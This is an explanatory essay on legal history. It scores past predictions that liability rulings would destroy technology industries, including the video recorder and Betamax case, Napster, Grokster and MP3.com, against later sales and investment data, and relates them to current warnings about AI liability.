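# Predictions that liability rulings would kill a technology industry, and what followed

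## What does it mean to say a ruling will kill an industry?

Companies that sell a new technology are often sued over what their customers do with it or the injuries it causes. Their lawyers and trade groups commonly argue that a ruling against the company would ruin the industry or stop innovation in it. Gary Shapiro, head of the Consumer Technology Association, a US trade group for more than 1,300 companies, gave a typical example in April 2026. Websites in the United States are generally not liable for what their users post. Shapiro warned in *The War on Platforms is a War on Innovation* that without similar protection, every AI system that handles other people's content "becomes a lawsuit magnet", which would slow progress in AI.

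Businesses, scholars and lobbyists have warned that liability rulings would kill video recorders, file sharing, search engines and software, and many of those warnings are now old enough to check. Checking them requires some knowledge of the law, because each warning depends on what a court could order and against whom. It also requires a rule for deciding when a prediction has failed.

### Copyright: who is liable, and for how much

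Copyright gives the creator of a work the exclusive right to copy it, distribute it and perform it in public. Anyone who does these things without permission is a direct infringer. Technology companies mostly face a different claim, because their customers do the copying and the companies only supply the machine, software or connection. This claim is called contributory infringement, which means liability for helping or encouraging other people to infringe.

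Courts have changed their view of how much a company can help others infringe copyright before it becomes liable. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) begins with a 1911 case about a company that made an unlicensed film of *Ben-Hur* and advertised it to theaters. From 1971, the federal appeals courts applied a broad test under which a company was liable if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. The Supreme Court limited this liability in 1984, in the case over Sony's Betamax video recorder, by holding that a company may sell copying equipment capable of substantial lawful uses. In 2005, it ruled against the file-sharing company Grokster and added that a company that sets out to promote infringement is liable even if its product has lawful uses.

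In March 2026, the Supreme Court refused to hold Cox Communications, an internet access provider, responsible for subscribers who shared music illegally. According to Mann in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, a provider is liable under that decision only if it induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Knowing that some customers infringe is not enough. A file-sharing company that lost in 2001 was therefore judged under a test the Court has since rejected, which matters to anyone applying the lesson of an old case today. The Cox decision did not change a separate rule, vicarious liability, which applies when a company could have controlled the infringement and profited directly from it.

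Fair use is the US rule that allows some copying without permission. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Fair Use Index* sets out the four factors that courts weigh: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for the original. No formula sets a safe number of words or pages, and courts decide each case on its own facts. One company's defeat need not affect the whole industry, because a rival that copies differently or for another purpose may still win.

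The sums at stake explain much of the alarm behind forecasts of ruin. A copyright owner who wins can choose statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. Under the U.S. Code (2025), these range from $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. An innocent infringer may owe as little as $200, as Sprigman (2022) notes. The total can depend far more on the number of works, and on what the jury thinks the company knew, than on any measured harm. The jury in the Cox case awarded slightly less than $100,000 for each of 10,017 works, or about $1 billion. The total for the same works could have ranged from about $7.5 million at the ordinary minimum to about $1.5 billion at the maximum for willful infringement. A company that infringed a million works would owe $750 million even at $750 per work.

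Besides awarding damages, a court can issue an injunction, an order to stop doing something, which can shut down even a company with plenty of cash. Napster, the first famous file-sharing service, shut down because it could not comply with one.

### The two shields for online companies

Congress has twice limited online companies' liability for their users' acts. One of these limits, which covers copyright, dates from 1998. Internet companies had feared that liability for infringing material on their platforms would damage their business models and "stifle technological innovation", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) Safe Harbor Provisions for Online Service Providers* (2020). The agency's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* describes a similar concern in Congress about "crippling financial liability" for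 internet intermediaries.

Congress passed a safe harbor, a rule that shields a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. It covers companies that carry internet traffic, store it temporarily, host what users upload, or run search and linking tools. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* explains that a company that qualifies owes no money damages for its users' infringement and faces only narrow injunctions. To qualify, a company does not have to look for infringement, but it must have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers and, unless it merely carries traffic, must quickly take material down when a copyright owner sends a valid notice.

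Falling outside the safe harbor does not by itself make a company liable. Over two years, the internet provider Cox disconnected only 32 subscribers for repeat infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills, and an appeals court held that it had forfeited the protection. Cox still won in the end because the copyright owners had to prove that it had contributed to the infringement, and they failed to do so.

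Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, covers most other kinds of claim, and under it websites are generally not liable as publishers of what their users post. Brannon and Holmes (2024), in *Section 230*, list the exceptions, which include federal criminal law, some sex-trafficking claims and all of intellectual property law. A website that faces a copyright suit must therefore rely on the 1998 rules. Section 230 also protects a company only for information that someone else provided, not for offending material that the company helped to develop. This law, too, was a response to a fear of liability. *CA AR117*, a California Assembly resolution about the statute, traces it to court decisions suggesting that platforms that moderated their users' posts could be liable for them.

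How strongly Section 230 still shields companies is in dispute. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Section 230 is a defense against liability and not an immunity from being sued. Masnick and Beadon, in *section 230*, object that the law's real value lay in getting weak cases dismissed early. They are concerned with legal costs, which a company bears even if it never loses. Shapiro quotes Daphne Keller, a Stanford law professor, who told a Senate hearing that platforms without Section 230 would face years or decades of uncertainty and legal expense. Large platforms might withstand that, but smaller ones often can't. Warning about the cost of lawsuits is different from predicting the effect of a ruling, though the same person may do both.

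### Product liability

When a product hurts someone, the claim falls under tort law. *Punishing Robots* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) defines a tort as an action that causes harm or loss and makes the person who commits it legally liable. Product liability is the branch of tort law that holds makers and sellers responsible for harm caused by defective products.

The maker of a product that injures someone can be liable under negligence or strict liability. Under negligence, the injured person must prove that the maker took too little care. Under strict liability, they need only prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, however careful the maker was. Suppose a ladder collapses because of a hidden flaw in one rung. A maker who inspected every ladder with reasonable care was not negligent but is still strictly liable. The difference often narrows when the complaint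 is about a product's design, because courts then tend to ask whether a safer design was reasonably available, which resembles the test for negligence.

Copyright is federal law, so one Supreme Court decision can change it nationwide. US states make most product liability law, and it develops case by case, so a warning about product liability is seldom about one ruling. It is more likely to be about a series of verdicts or a rule that spreads from state to state. The business scholar Michael Porter was criticizing the American system as a whole when he complained in 1990 that product liability was "so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation".

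### Warnings from established industries and from new ones

An established industry may warn that it will die unless courts hold the makers of a new technology liable, while those makers may warn that being held liable would kill their own industry. These predictions are about opposite outcomes of the same case, although writers on technology panics tend to group them together.

The best-known quotation in this field comes from Jack Valenti, who testified to Congress in 1982 on behalf of an established industry, the film studios, about what the video recorder would do to them. If Valenti was wrong, the studios overrated the danger of the recorder, but that does not show whether the companies that made recorders could have survived a defeat in court.

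A ruling can directly test only one of the two warnings. Because Sony won in 1984, people could see how the studios fared with the video recorder on the market, but not how the recorder business would have fared under liability. Napster's defeat in 2001 tested the newcomers' warning about liability instead.

Both sides benefit from sounding desperate, and both have sometimes asked for a great deal. Masnick, in *When You Let Incumbents Veto Innovation, You Get Less Innovation*, cites a court brief by Ralph Oman, a former head of the US Copyright Office. According to Masnick, Oman suggested that Congress treat a new technology that affects existing content companies' business models as illegal until lawmakers approve it. What follows, though, deals mainly with the new industry's warning about its own liability, because AI developers and their allies now make that warning.

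### Scoring a prediction

To assess a warning that a ruling will kill an industry, a reader needs to know who made it and what they stood to gain, which ruling or rule it depended on, what was supposed to die and by when, and what happened afterward.

The prediction in Shapiro's article would be hard to test. He has an interest in the outcome because his members would bear the liability, and early in his career he coordinated supporting briefs in the Betamax case. He may still be right, and companies do know their own finances better than outsiders. But he would probably have issued the warning whether or not it was true, so it is weak evidence. His condition is fairly clear, since he is warning about what happens if AI lacks protection like Section 230. But the harm he predicts is "slower progress", with no measure and no date. If Congress repealed Section 230 and AI kept improving, he could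 reply that it would otherwise have improved faster.

Predictions that a ruling will "chill", "stifle" or "retard" innovation are hard to test because they claim there will be less innovation than there would have been without the ruling, which nobody can observe. Galasso and Luo add that greater liability can discourage products riskier than the existing ones while encouraging safer ones, so innovation may fall in one area and rise in another. An industry's survival doesn't show whether such effects occurred, though comparing affected and unaffected firms sometimes can. A vague warning is therefore scored only where the speaker tied it to something countable, such as products withdrawn or money not invested.

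A prediction that a ruling will kill something should also specify whether it means a firm, a product, a category of product, investment in a field or an entire industry. Napster closed, but online music survived, and Masnick, who thinks the ruling did great damage, describes the licensed streaming service Spotify as Napster's heir apparent. The industry's survival does not prove that the ruling was harmless, though. Masnick also argues that investors stayed away from digital music after the case, and that services like Spotify arrived about a dozen years later than they should have. A prediction in 2000 that a ruling against Napster would close the company was right, but a prediction that it would end online music was wrong. A prediction about investment needs separate evidence.

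Few speakers name a date, so the fair period for judging most predictions is how long the ruling or rule stayed in force, allowing some time for businesses to react. Each prediction gets one of four results, listed at the end of its case history below.

| Result | When a prediction receives it |
|---|---|
| Tested and wrong | The feared ruling or rule came and stayed long enough to act, and the thing that was to die survived. |
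| Tested and borne out | The feared ruling or rule came and stayed long enough to act, and the predicted damage followed. The score states the level: firm, product, category of product, investment or industry. |
| Untested | The condition never came about, usually because the company won, the case settled or the court avoided the question. |
| Legislative rescue | A law removed or capped the liability before anyone could see its full effect. |

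The "long enough to act" condition excludes some dramatic defeats. The billion-dollar jury verdict against Cox looked like the event that access providers dreaded, but an appeals court ordered a new trial on damages in 2024, and the Supreme Court rejected the finding of liability two years later. Predictions about what such a verdict would do to access providers therefore remain untested.

When an industry wins its case, the prediction that a loss would kill it goes untested. If the industry then flourishes, its growth can seem to prove either that the fear was foolish or that the victory saved it. Shapiro takes the second view of the Betamax decision, which he credits with having "paved the way" for the video recorder, the internet and AI. But the growth is consistent with both readings, because it doesn't show what would have happened after a loss.

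Legislative rescues are even harder to interpret. Galasso and Luo list several outside the internet: a 1986 law that limited vaccine makers' liability and set up no-fault compensation for the injured, a 1994 law that freed makers of small aircraft from liability for planes more than eighteen years old, and a 1998 law that exempted most suppliers of raw materials for medical implants. Lawmakers may have stepped in because an industry was about to collapse, or because it lobbied well. The rescue alone shows only that the warning persuaded them. Learning more requires checking whether firms had already left the market, stopped making a product or lost their suppliers before the law passed.

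## What happened to video recorders and to Hollywood?

In November 1975, Sony began selling the Betamax, a machine that records television programs on tape. Universal City Studios and Walt Disney Productions sued Sony the next year. *Copyright Law* (Wallace, 1982), a Congressional Research Service brief on the dispute, reports that the studios asked the court to stop Sony from making and selling the machine. Their main claim was that Sony was liable for contributory infringement because its customers taped films off the air.

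A federal trial judge ruled for Sony in 1979, holding that taping at home for private use was fair use. On October 19, 1981, the Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling, holding that home taping was not fair use and that Sony was liable for its customers' copying. It suggested damages, an injunction or a continuing royalty, but left the choice to the trial court. The Supreme Court took the case in June 1982, before the trial court had chosen a remedy, and heard argument in January and again in October 1983.

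On January 17, 1984, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for Sony. The majority held that recording a broadcast to watch it later ("time-shifting") was fair use. It also cleared Sony of contributory infringement because the Betamax was capable of substantial noninfringing uses. Courts later had to apply that test to file-sharing software. By the time of the ruling, Sony had been the losing party for two years and three months, long enough to show how the recorder business fared after a defeat in court.

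### What the studios predicted

Jack Valenti, president of the Motion Picture Association of America, testified to a House subcommittee in April 1982. People remember him for saying that the video recorder was to film producers and the public what "the Boston strangler" was to "the woman home alone". He was answering Charles Ferris, a lobbyist for the recorder makers, who had called the machine the best friend American film producers ever had. Valenti also made an economic argument in the surrounding testimony, which *Valenti on the VCR* (2006) reproduces at length.

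Valenti said that six out of ten films never earned back their investment, so studios depended on "aftermarkets", the markets for a film after its cinema run, such as television. He predicted that recorders would strip those markets of profit and cause "devastation in this marketplace". He cited an October 1981 survey in which 87 percent of recorder owners erased or skipped commercials. This mattered to studios because broadcasters buy films with the money advertisers pay to reach viewers. He also warned that "we are going to bleed and bleed and hemorrhage" unless Congress acted. He had just given figures for the US trade deficit with Japan in electronics, so "we" may mean the country as much as the studios.

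Stephen Kroft, the studios' lawyer, told the justices about a service that the ABC network was about to launch, according to the Supreme Court transcript of the October argument in *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc* (1983). ABC would broadcast scrambled programs between 2 and 6 in the morning, and customers would pay to record and unscramble them. ABC projected revenue of more than $500 million a year by 1990. Kroft argued that people would not pay for this if they could record everything else for free. He also cited a trade estimate that Americans would buy about 55 million blank cassettes in 1983 and only 8 million prerecorded ones.

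Universal's executives disagreed about the danger. Sony's lawyer, Dean Dunlavey, told the justices that Universal's president, Sidney Sheinberg, had testified at trial that the recorder would be "the ruination of the movie industry". The next witness, Lew Wasserman, head of Universal and its parent company MCA, said that forecasts of doom in entertainment had historically been wrong.

### What Sony and the electronics trade predicted

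Dunlavey also predicted ruin. At the Supreme Court argument in January 1983, he said that upholding the Ninth Circuit would leave more than five million recorder owners "at the mercy of any copyright owner" (*Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc*, 1983). Universal had already sued some 50 other suppliers and filed a second suit against Sony, alleging that Betamax owners had copied every program Universal had ever put on television. The studios wanted an injunction, damages of $250 for every program that every owner taped, or both. In October, Dunlavey told the justices that no manufacturer in the world could withstand that.

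The arithmetic gives his warning some support. The original case concerned only 32 programs taped by four people, which comes to $8,000 at $250 per program. But if five million owners had each taped one program belonging to the studios, the bill would have been $1.25 billion. *Court rules in favor of VCRs*, a 1984 wire report in The Michigan Daily, described recorders as a $3-billion-a-year industry. At three programs per owner, the bill would have been $3.75 billion, more than the industry took in a year.

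It is unclear whether the studios would have obtained such a remedy. At trial, Kroft had asked the judge to ban production of the Betamax, recall the machines already sold and "disembowel" them so that they could no longer record. In January 1983 he told the Supreme Court that a ruling for the studios would not necessarily ban future sales. The trial court could let Sony keep selling in return for a license fee, an arrangement that Kroft said Sony's president had favored six years earlier. But when a justice asked whether every other owner of television programs could also claim a royalty, Kroft said yes, which meant that Sony could not have known how much it would owe in total.

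Congress, meanwhile, was considering two responses to the Ninth Circuit's ruling. Within two days of the ruling, members introduced bills to exempt private home taping from copyright. In December 1981, Senator Charles Mathias proposed keeping the exemption but charging manufacturers a royalty on each recorder and blank tape, at a rate set by a federal tribunal. Representative Don Edwards introduced a similar plan in the House. His plan, which Valenti supported, would also have required shops to get a studio's permission before renting out its films. In 1983, Mathias and Edwards put rentals into separate bills and proposed that the two industries negotiate the royalty, with binding arbitration if they failed to agree.

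Recorder makers and retailers formed the Home Recording Rights Coalition. According to the New York Law Journal, it ran a massive grassroots campaign to get Congress to reverse the Ninth Circuit quickly. A lobbying sheet from the time, *Consumer Rights v. Studio Greed*, attacked the Mathias and Edwards plans as a "royalty tax".

Dunlavey, Sony's lawyer, was asking the justices to overturn a judgment against his client when he claimed that manufacturers could not survive. The arguments against the royalty that Wallace summarizes are milder. Ferris, speaking for the coalition, said that recorders did not harm copyright owners and gave the public more access to their works. The economist Nina Cornell said that collecting and distributing royalties would require a costly new regulatory program, and that rental prices would rise significantly if shops needed the studios' permission. A week after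 the Ninth Circuit ruled, *VCR court ruling* (1981), in the trade newsletter Television Digest, described a tax on recorders as a possible "administrative horror".

### Recorder sales while the ruling stood

Sales of recorders to US dealers rose every year after the Ninth Circuit ruled.

| Year | Sales to dealers | State of the case |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | About 1.4 million | Ninth Circuit rules against Sony in October |
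| 1982 | 2.0 million | Ruling stands |
| 1983 | About 4.1 million | Ruling stands |
| 1984 | 7.6 million | Supreme Court reverses in January |

Sales doubled in 1983, when the ruling was in place for the whole year, and rose about 87 percent in 1984, after Sony won. The 1982 and 1983 figures come from Television Digest (1984), and the 1984 figure comes from the Electronic Industries Association, via the Los Angeles Times (1985).

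The trade association's total for video recorder sales in 1984 is 7.6 million. Some web pages give about 17.7 million, which would make the Supreme Court's decision look like the start of the boom. *History of Video Technology*, a page on a University of Michigan site, has sales jumping from 7,616,000 to 17,744,000 "after the suit". This must be a mistake, because the first number is already the total for 1984. Television Digest (1985) forecast sales of 11.5 million for 1985 and described that as a continuing boom. Even for 1987 the association projected only 14.5 million, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). The larger number may be a count of machines in homes. Dunlavey expected there to be 9.5 million by the end of 1983, and adding the sales of 1984 gives 17.1 million.

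Recorder sales might have risen even faster without the ruling. Sales of other products offer a rough comparison. Television Digest estimated that dealers bought 100 percent more recorders in 1983 than the year before, 35 percent more videodisc players and 23 percent more color televisions. The disc player is the more useful comparison because it was also new and showed films at home, but it could not record, so the case did not threaten it. It was also a less useful machine, which may explain the gap. Still, if legal fear held recorder sales back, they grew faster than sales of a rival product without the legal problem.

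Manufacturers kept planning for growth. In January 1983, with the ruling in force, RCA forecast that recorder sales would rise 35 percent that year to 2.7 million, according to a company statement reproduced on CED Magic, a site about RCA's videodisc system. The forecast proved far too low. In early January 1984, two weeks before the Supreme Court's decision, Zenith was preparing to launch a full line of VHS recorders, Kodak was about to announce its own video products, and Japanese makers were expecting Korean rivals to enter the market in large numbers.

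This is nevertheless weak evidence about Dunlavey's prediction, because he had warned about the remedies and none had taken effect. The ruling established that Sony was liable, but no injunction was in force and no court had ordered Sony to pay damages or a royalty. Buyers had little to fear either. Universal had said publicly that it would not sue them, and when Kroft discussed home users in October, Justice Thurgood Marshall told him to "dream on" if he thought they would throw their machines away.

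Companies may also have kept selling because they expected the Supreme Court or Congress to rescue them. Wallace reports that lobbyists on both sides believed some kind of law would pass in 1981 or 1982, though none did. But confidence in a Supreme Court win can't be the whole explanation, because at least one close observer of the trade expected sales to boom despite a loss. On January 2, 1984, Television Digest predicted that the justices would uphold the main parts of the Ninth Circuit's ruling and that Congress would then work on a royalty fee. The same issue forecast sales of 6 million recorders that year, up 47 percent.

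Sales beat that forecast by 1.6 million. The Supreme Court's decision may not explain the difference, because the newsletter admitted that its forecast for 1983 had been far too low as well. Prices were also falling fast. The newsletter expected the cheapest recorders to cost less than $299 by the end of 1984, so little that manufacturers would struggle to make a profit on them. Lower prices could have raised demand enough to hide a considerable loss of sales from legal uncertainty, and unit sales don't measure profits.

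### What home video earned the studios

Valenti's warning had a proper test, because the recorder stayed on the market without the royalty the studios wanted. After losing at the Supreme Court, they lobbied for a small charge on blank tapes, but Congress refused, noting how much more the studios were earning from home video.

The growth had begun during the lawsuit. At the time of the trial, Universal and Disney were not selling films on cassette because, as Dunlavey told the Supreme Court, they did not want to help a technology they were fighting. By 1983 both were selling them. According to a trade survey in Television Digest, MCA sold 728,000 cassettes that year and Disney sold 546,000, together 14 percent of the market. MCA had just reported the highest six-month revenue in its history.

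The survey also weakens Kroft's comparison of blank and prerecorded tapes. Its respondents generally expected rentals to keep outnumbering sales by nine to one, so many households could pay to watch the same prerecorded cassette, while a blank one usually served a single owner.

By the end of 1985, home video sales roughly equaled box office revenue. Accounts differ on whether they moved ahead in 1986 or 1987. The date can depend on whether one counts what customers spent or what studios received, because a shop could rent out a cassette many times after paying the studio once. Either way, the aftermarket that Valenti expected recorders to destroy had overtaken the cinema within about five years of his testimony. By 1995, home video supplied more than half of Hollywood's American revenue, and cinemas less than a quarter.

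For a while the figures had seemed to support him. Summer box office revenue in 1985 was 25 percent lower than in 1984, and many people blamed the recorder. But by 1987 cinemas were having a record season, and some in the trade credited rented films with reviving the public's interest in seeing new ones in cinemas. Some of the narrower claims may also have been right. Viewers did skip commercials, and taping may have reduced what stations would pay for reruns. But any losses were small compared with the new income.

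Valenti kept issuing warnings even after home video had caught up with the box office. In September 1986 he asked a Senate panel to make manufacturers fit recorders with a device to block cassette-to-cassette copying, which he called "a deadly virus", according to the Los Angeles Times' *VCR Anti-Copying Device Urged* (1986). He may have had a point about piracy, but legislators can learn little about how an industry is doing from a trade group that is equally alarmed in good times and bad.

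The studios might well have prospered under a royalty too. A modest fee on a machine whose price was dropping every year would probably not have stopped people from buying it, and Television Digest expected a boom with a fee in prospect. The recorder's success therefore doesn't show that the royalty was a bad idea or that the studios had no fair claim to one, but it does count against Valenti's argument for the royalty, that films' aftermarkets would collapse without protection.

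The remedy that Kroft first requested might have hurt his own clients. He told the justices that the market for prerecorded films did not depend on recorders, because a machine that only played tapes would serve as well. Dunlavey answered that the public had never wanted playback-only machines and pointed to the poor sales of the disc players that the studios' side made. Sales in 1983 support Dunlavey's point, since dealers bought about 300,000 disc players and more than 4 million recorders. Disc players had other handicaps, so these figures don't show what would have happened if a court had disabled every recorder. But they suggest that many people bought a machine to tape television and then used it to watch rented films. If so, a complete victory in 1979 would have deprived the studios of a large part of the business that later supplied most of their revenue.

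The studios' warnings can be scored only if recorders remained on sale without a royalty, and Sony's only if a court imposed the remedies Dunlavey described.

| Who made the prediction | What they expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Valenti, for the studios | Without protection from Congress, recorders would devastate films' aftermarkets | Tested and wrong |
| Sheinberg, of Universal | The recorder would ruin the film industry | Tested and wrong |
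| Dunlavey, for Sony | No manufacturer could withstand an injunction and damages of $250 per taped program | Untested: no court imposed either |
| Cornell, testifying against the royalty bill | Royalties would need a costly new program, and studio control of rentals would raise prices | Untested: Congress enacted neither measure for video |

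## Did the Napster and Grokster rulings stop online innovation?

Several online music companies that copyright owners sued around 2000 had to pay, and most closed, whereas Sony never had to pay damages or take a recorder off the market. Courts ruled against MP3.com in 2000, Napster in 2001 and Grokster in 2005, so predictions about the effects of such rulings can be checked against what happened.

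### What the companies did and what they lost

MP3.com bought thousands of CDs and copied them onto its servers so that subscribers who proved they owned a disc could play it over the internet. According to Quimbee's *UMG Recordings, Inc. v. MP3.com, Inc*, the company argued that this was fair use. Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, disagreed, and in September 2000 set statutory damages at $25,000 per CD. MP3.com said at most 4,700 of the CDs belonged to Universal Music Group, while Universal put the number near 10,000. MP3.com therefore owed Universal alone between $118 million and $250 million.

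MP3.com never paid that much. It settled with Universal for $53.4 million, covering damages and legal fees, according to Pinsent Masons' *MP3.com settles with Universal for $53 million*, which also reported that four other record companies had already settled for about $20 million each. Universal also licensed its recordings to the service, according to Streaming Media's *MP3.com to Pay $53.4 million to UMG*. Universal's parent company, Vivendi, bought MP3.com the next year.

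Napster's users sent music files directly to each other, and Napster ran a central directory of who had which song. On February 12, 2001, the Ninth Circuit held that the users were infringing copyright and that Napster was liable for contributing to infringement it knew about. It also held Napster vicariously liable because the company profited from infringement it could have controlled.

In July 2000, the trial judge ordered Napster to stop helping people copy the record companies' music without permission. The Ninth Circuit suspended that order during the appeal, as *Summary of the Ninth Circuit's Decision* recounts, and then asked the judge to modify it. Napster could not survive the new order either, because it required the company to filter out every infringing file. Napster settled for about $26 million and went bankrupt, according to the University of Oregon's *Contributory and Vicarious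 Liability for Peer-to-Peer File Sharing Services*. The software company Roxio bought the Napster name.

Napster's central directory had given the court one thing to shut down. Grokster and a rival called StreamCast avoided this weakness by distributing free software that let users find each other's files without one. They made money from advertising. Two lower courts ruled in their favor because the software, like the Betamax, had substantial lawful uses.

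On June 27, 2005, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed those rulings. It held that a company is liable if it distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" and takes active steps toward that end, a standard lawyers call the inducement rule. The Court noted that both companies had pursued former Napster users, that neither had tried to filter out infringing files, and that more infringement meant more advertising revenue. It added that failing to filter would not be enough by itself to make a company liable.

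Grokster settled for $50 million and shut down its service that November, according to an update to law professor Eric Goldman's commentary, *Grokster Supreme Court Ruling*. StreamCast continued to litigate, but a trial court held it liable in September 2006. LimeWire, another popular file-sharing program, lasted until a court issued an injunction against it in 2010.

### What people said Grokster's defeat would do

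Grokster's supporters predicted harm well beyond file sharing. Marks's *Debunking the "Stifling Innovation" Myth* quotes a brief in which the National Venture Capital Association told the Supreme Court that a ruling against Grokster "would have a devastating impact" on the development of legitimate new products. Mark Cuban, an internet billionaire who helped pay for Grokster's defense, wrote on his blog in March 2005 that innovation might survive a defeat, but only big corporations would be able to afford it. The law firm WilmerHale told venture investors that the ruling would affect any company whose technology copied, distributed, displayed or broadcast media.

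The warnings continued after the decision. *A Supreme Chill For P2P Technology?* (Mark, 2005) quotes StreamCast's lawyer, Charles Baker, who thought the ruling would "hammer the technology industry going forward". Fred von Lohmann of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, predicted "a new era of legal uncertainty for technology developers". At a conference a month later, he said the ruling would chill innovation by forcing technology companies to partner with entertainment companies before making a move (Goad, 2005, *Panel Talks Life, Post-Grokster*). The law professor Lawrence Lessig expected ten years of chilled innovation.

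Some people on the technology side were much calmer. Gigi Sohn, president of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, welcomed a ruling that punished infringers and left the technology alone. Eric Goldman predicted that damages would overwhelm Grokster and StreamCast but that the decision would change almost nobody else's behavior. He expected people to keep sharing files, using new programs that were not advertised as tools for infringement.

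Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, argued in Communications of the ACM that the studios had failed in their real aim, which was to get the Court to abandon or rewrite the Betamax test. Among other rules, they had proposed liability for any product used mainly to infringe and a duty to design products that prevent infringement. The Court adopted none of these. Samuelson therefore disagreed with Lessig and thought engineers could keep innovating as long as they did not encourage infringement. She also believed a victory for Grokster would have been worse for technology companies, because Congress would almost certainly have responded with a harsher law.

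Her reading limits what later events can prove about the venture capitalists' brief, which they wrote before anyone knew which rule the Court would choose. Grokster lost, which was the condition for their prediction, but on a ground that a careful company could avoid. Later events can therefore show how technology companies fared under the inducement rule, but not how they would have fared without the Betamax test.

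### Did investors abandon digital music?

The Napster ruling was harsher. Some of the best evidence about its effects comes from a 2012 study by Michael Carrier, a law professor at Rutgers University, who interviewed 31 chief executives, founders and vice presidents from technology companies, record companies and venture capital firms. TorrentFreak's *How Big Music Threatened Startups and Killed Innovation* names many of them, including a former head of Napster, the founders of the music services Audiogalaxy and imeem, and Hilary Rosen, former head of the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record companies' trade group.

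Carrier's interviewees said venture funding for digital music had become "a wasteland" and "a graveyard of music companies". Mass Law Blog's *Copyright and Innovation* (2012) reports that many of the investors had declined to invest in digital music after Napster, and that Carrier's study described a "lost decade". Michael Geist's *Copyright and Innovation* (2012) lists five losses that Carrier attributed to the ruling and related lawsuits: innovation, venture capital, markets, licensing and the "magic" of music.

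The interviewees blamed the size of the possible damages and the risk to individuals. One called statutory damages "effectively infinite". Record companies told another founder that they would leave his company alone and sue him personally, which would cost him $15 million to $20 million to defend. Another service had several million users and interest from leading investors. When the record companies sued, the service let them name their price for a license, but they wanted it shut down.

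In 2003, record companies also sued one of Napster's investors, the venture firm Hummer Winblad. The National Venture Capital Association wrote to a senator that suits like this could cripple technology funding, according to Internet News' *Napster's VC Firm Sued*. A judge let the case go forward in 2004, and Ropes & Gray's *Investors Face Potential Liability for Napster's Copyright Infringement* (2004) warned funds that they might be directly liable for infringement by companies they had funded. The law professor Tyler Ochoa predicted in the Los Angeles Times' *Defunct Napster's Saga Back in Court* that a loss for the investors would chill venture capital and could do terrible damage to "a vital sector of the economy". The investors eventually settled, so his prediction was never tested. But one of Carrier's interviewees said that the lawsuits alone had been a "cautionary tale" for "anyone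 with a checkbook".

In *Copyright and Innovation* (2013), a reply to his critics, Carrier explains that he sent all 31 interviewees the quotations he planned to use. Twenty-eight confirmed them or suggested small changes, and the law review checked the other three people's words against recordings. The interviewees could still have been mistaken, though. They were recalling events up to a decade old, and many had lost companies or money to the record labels. Carrier printed their remarks without names, which makes it hard for readers to allow for each speaker's interests. Google, which had its own copyright disputes, funded the research, according to *Innovation trumped by copyright law* (2012).

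The testimony from the labels' own side deserves more weight. A leading officer at one label admitted that the labels would "cripple the companies" by demanding advances so large that the startups failed, and he had no obvious reason to invent this. His account also suggests that much of the damage came from how the labels used their victory, and not only from liability itself. If a court had set a fixed royalty, for instance, the labels would have had less power to refuse a deal.

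The study's most serious weakness is that it has no comparison group. *Carrier (2012)*, an entry in Copyright Evidence's catalogue of copyright research, classes it as not comparative. Napster lost in court just as the dot-com crash was drying up venture funding for internet companies of every kind. People who saw funding for digital music vanish in 2001 could easily have blamed the ruling for some of the crash's effects. To separate the two, a researcher would have to compare digital music with similar businesses that the labels had no reason to sue. Later research made this kind of comparison for a 2008 ruling on remote video recorders.

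Steven Marks, the RIAA's general counsel, replied that venture investment in media and entertainment rose by more than 50 percent after Grokster lost. His footnote shows that this was the rise in the sector's share of all venture money, from 4.6 to 7.1 percent. In dollars, investment rose about 40 percent between 2004 and 2012, from $1.41 billion to $1.97 billion. Carrier objected that this category includes films, televisions, games and sports facilities, so it is a poor guide to digital music. Marks also cited more than $1 billion invested in music companies in 2011 and 2012, but that came after the decade Carrier was describing. Marks's figures are strong evidence that media investment as a whole did not collapse, but only weak evidence about digital music after 2001.

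The two men also disagreed about what would have happened if Napster had won. Carrier's interviewees, including some from the record industry, thought the labels would have had to make a deal. Marks could not see why Napster would have paid for licenses after winning the right to do without them. The film studios' experience partly supports Carrier, since they lost to Sony and then earned large sums from home video. But people who owned video recorders still had a reason to rent films, whereas Napster offered the labels' whole product for free.

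### Where the new services appeared

Peter Menell, a law professor at Berkeley, set out to test Lessig's prediction (Menell, 2009). He found its logic plausible, since huge damages might well drive inventors into other fields. But he listed ten technologies that seemed to be thriving even though people could use them to infringe copyright: the iPod, image search, MySpace, YouTube, Facebook, Google's book search, BitTorrent, the iPhone, Twitter and the Kindle. He argued that inventors would accept the legal risk because a hit product brought enormous rewards and cost fairly little to develop. He also thought liability could redirect innovation. The lawsuit against YouTube, for example, had encouraged companies to develop technology that identifies copyrighted material.

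Von Lohmann replied that most of these services were in fields covered by the safe harbors Congress created in 1998. He argued that innovators had crowded into those fields because they feared liability elsewhere. He saw no serious innovation in file-sharing technology since BitTorrent. Google's book search was an exception because Google had enough money to take the risk. When he suggested that statutory damages might bankrupt the company, one of its lawyers showed him that it could probably pay them from its cash reserves.

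Menell answered that researchers were still working extensively on distributed computing, and that a lack of new companies like Grokster did not mean a lack of innovation. He also thought the safe harbors were working as they should.

Seven of the ten examples on Menell's list existed before the Grokster ruling, which weakens the list as evidence. They include BitTorrent and the iPod, which both appeared in 2001, and YouTube, which opened to the public a few weeks before the decision. Only the iPhone, Twitter and the Kindle came later. YouTube is still useful evidence because it grew rapidly after the ruling, and Google paid $1.65 billion for it in October 2006 despite its obvious copyright problems, although YouTube could also claim a safe harbor.

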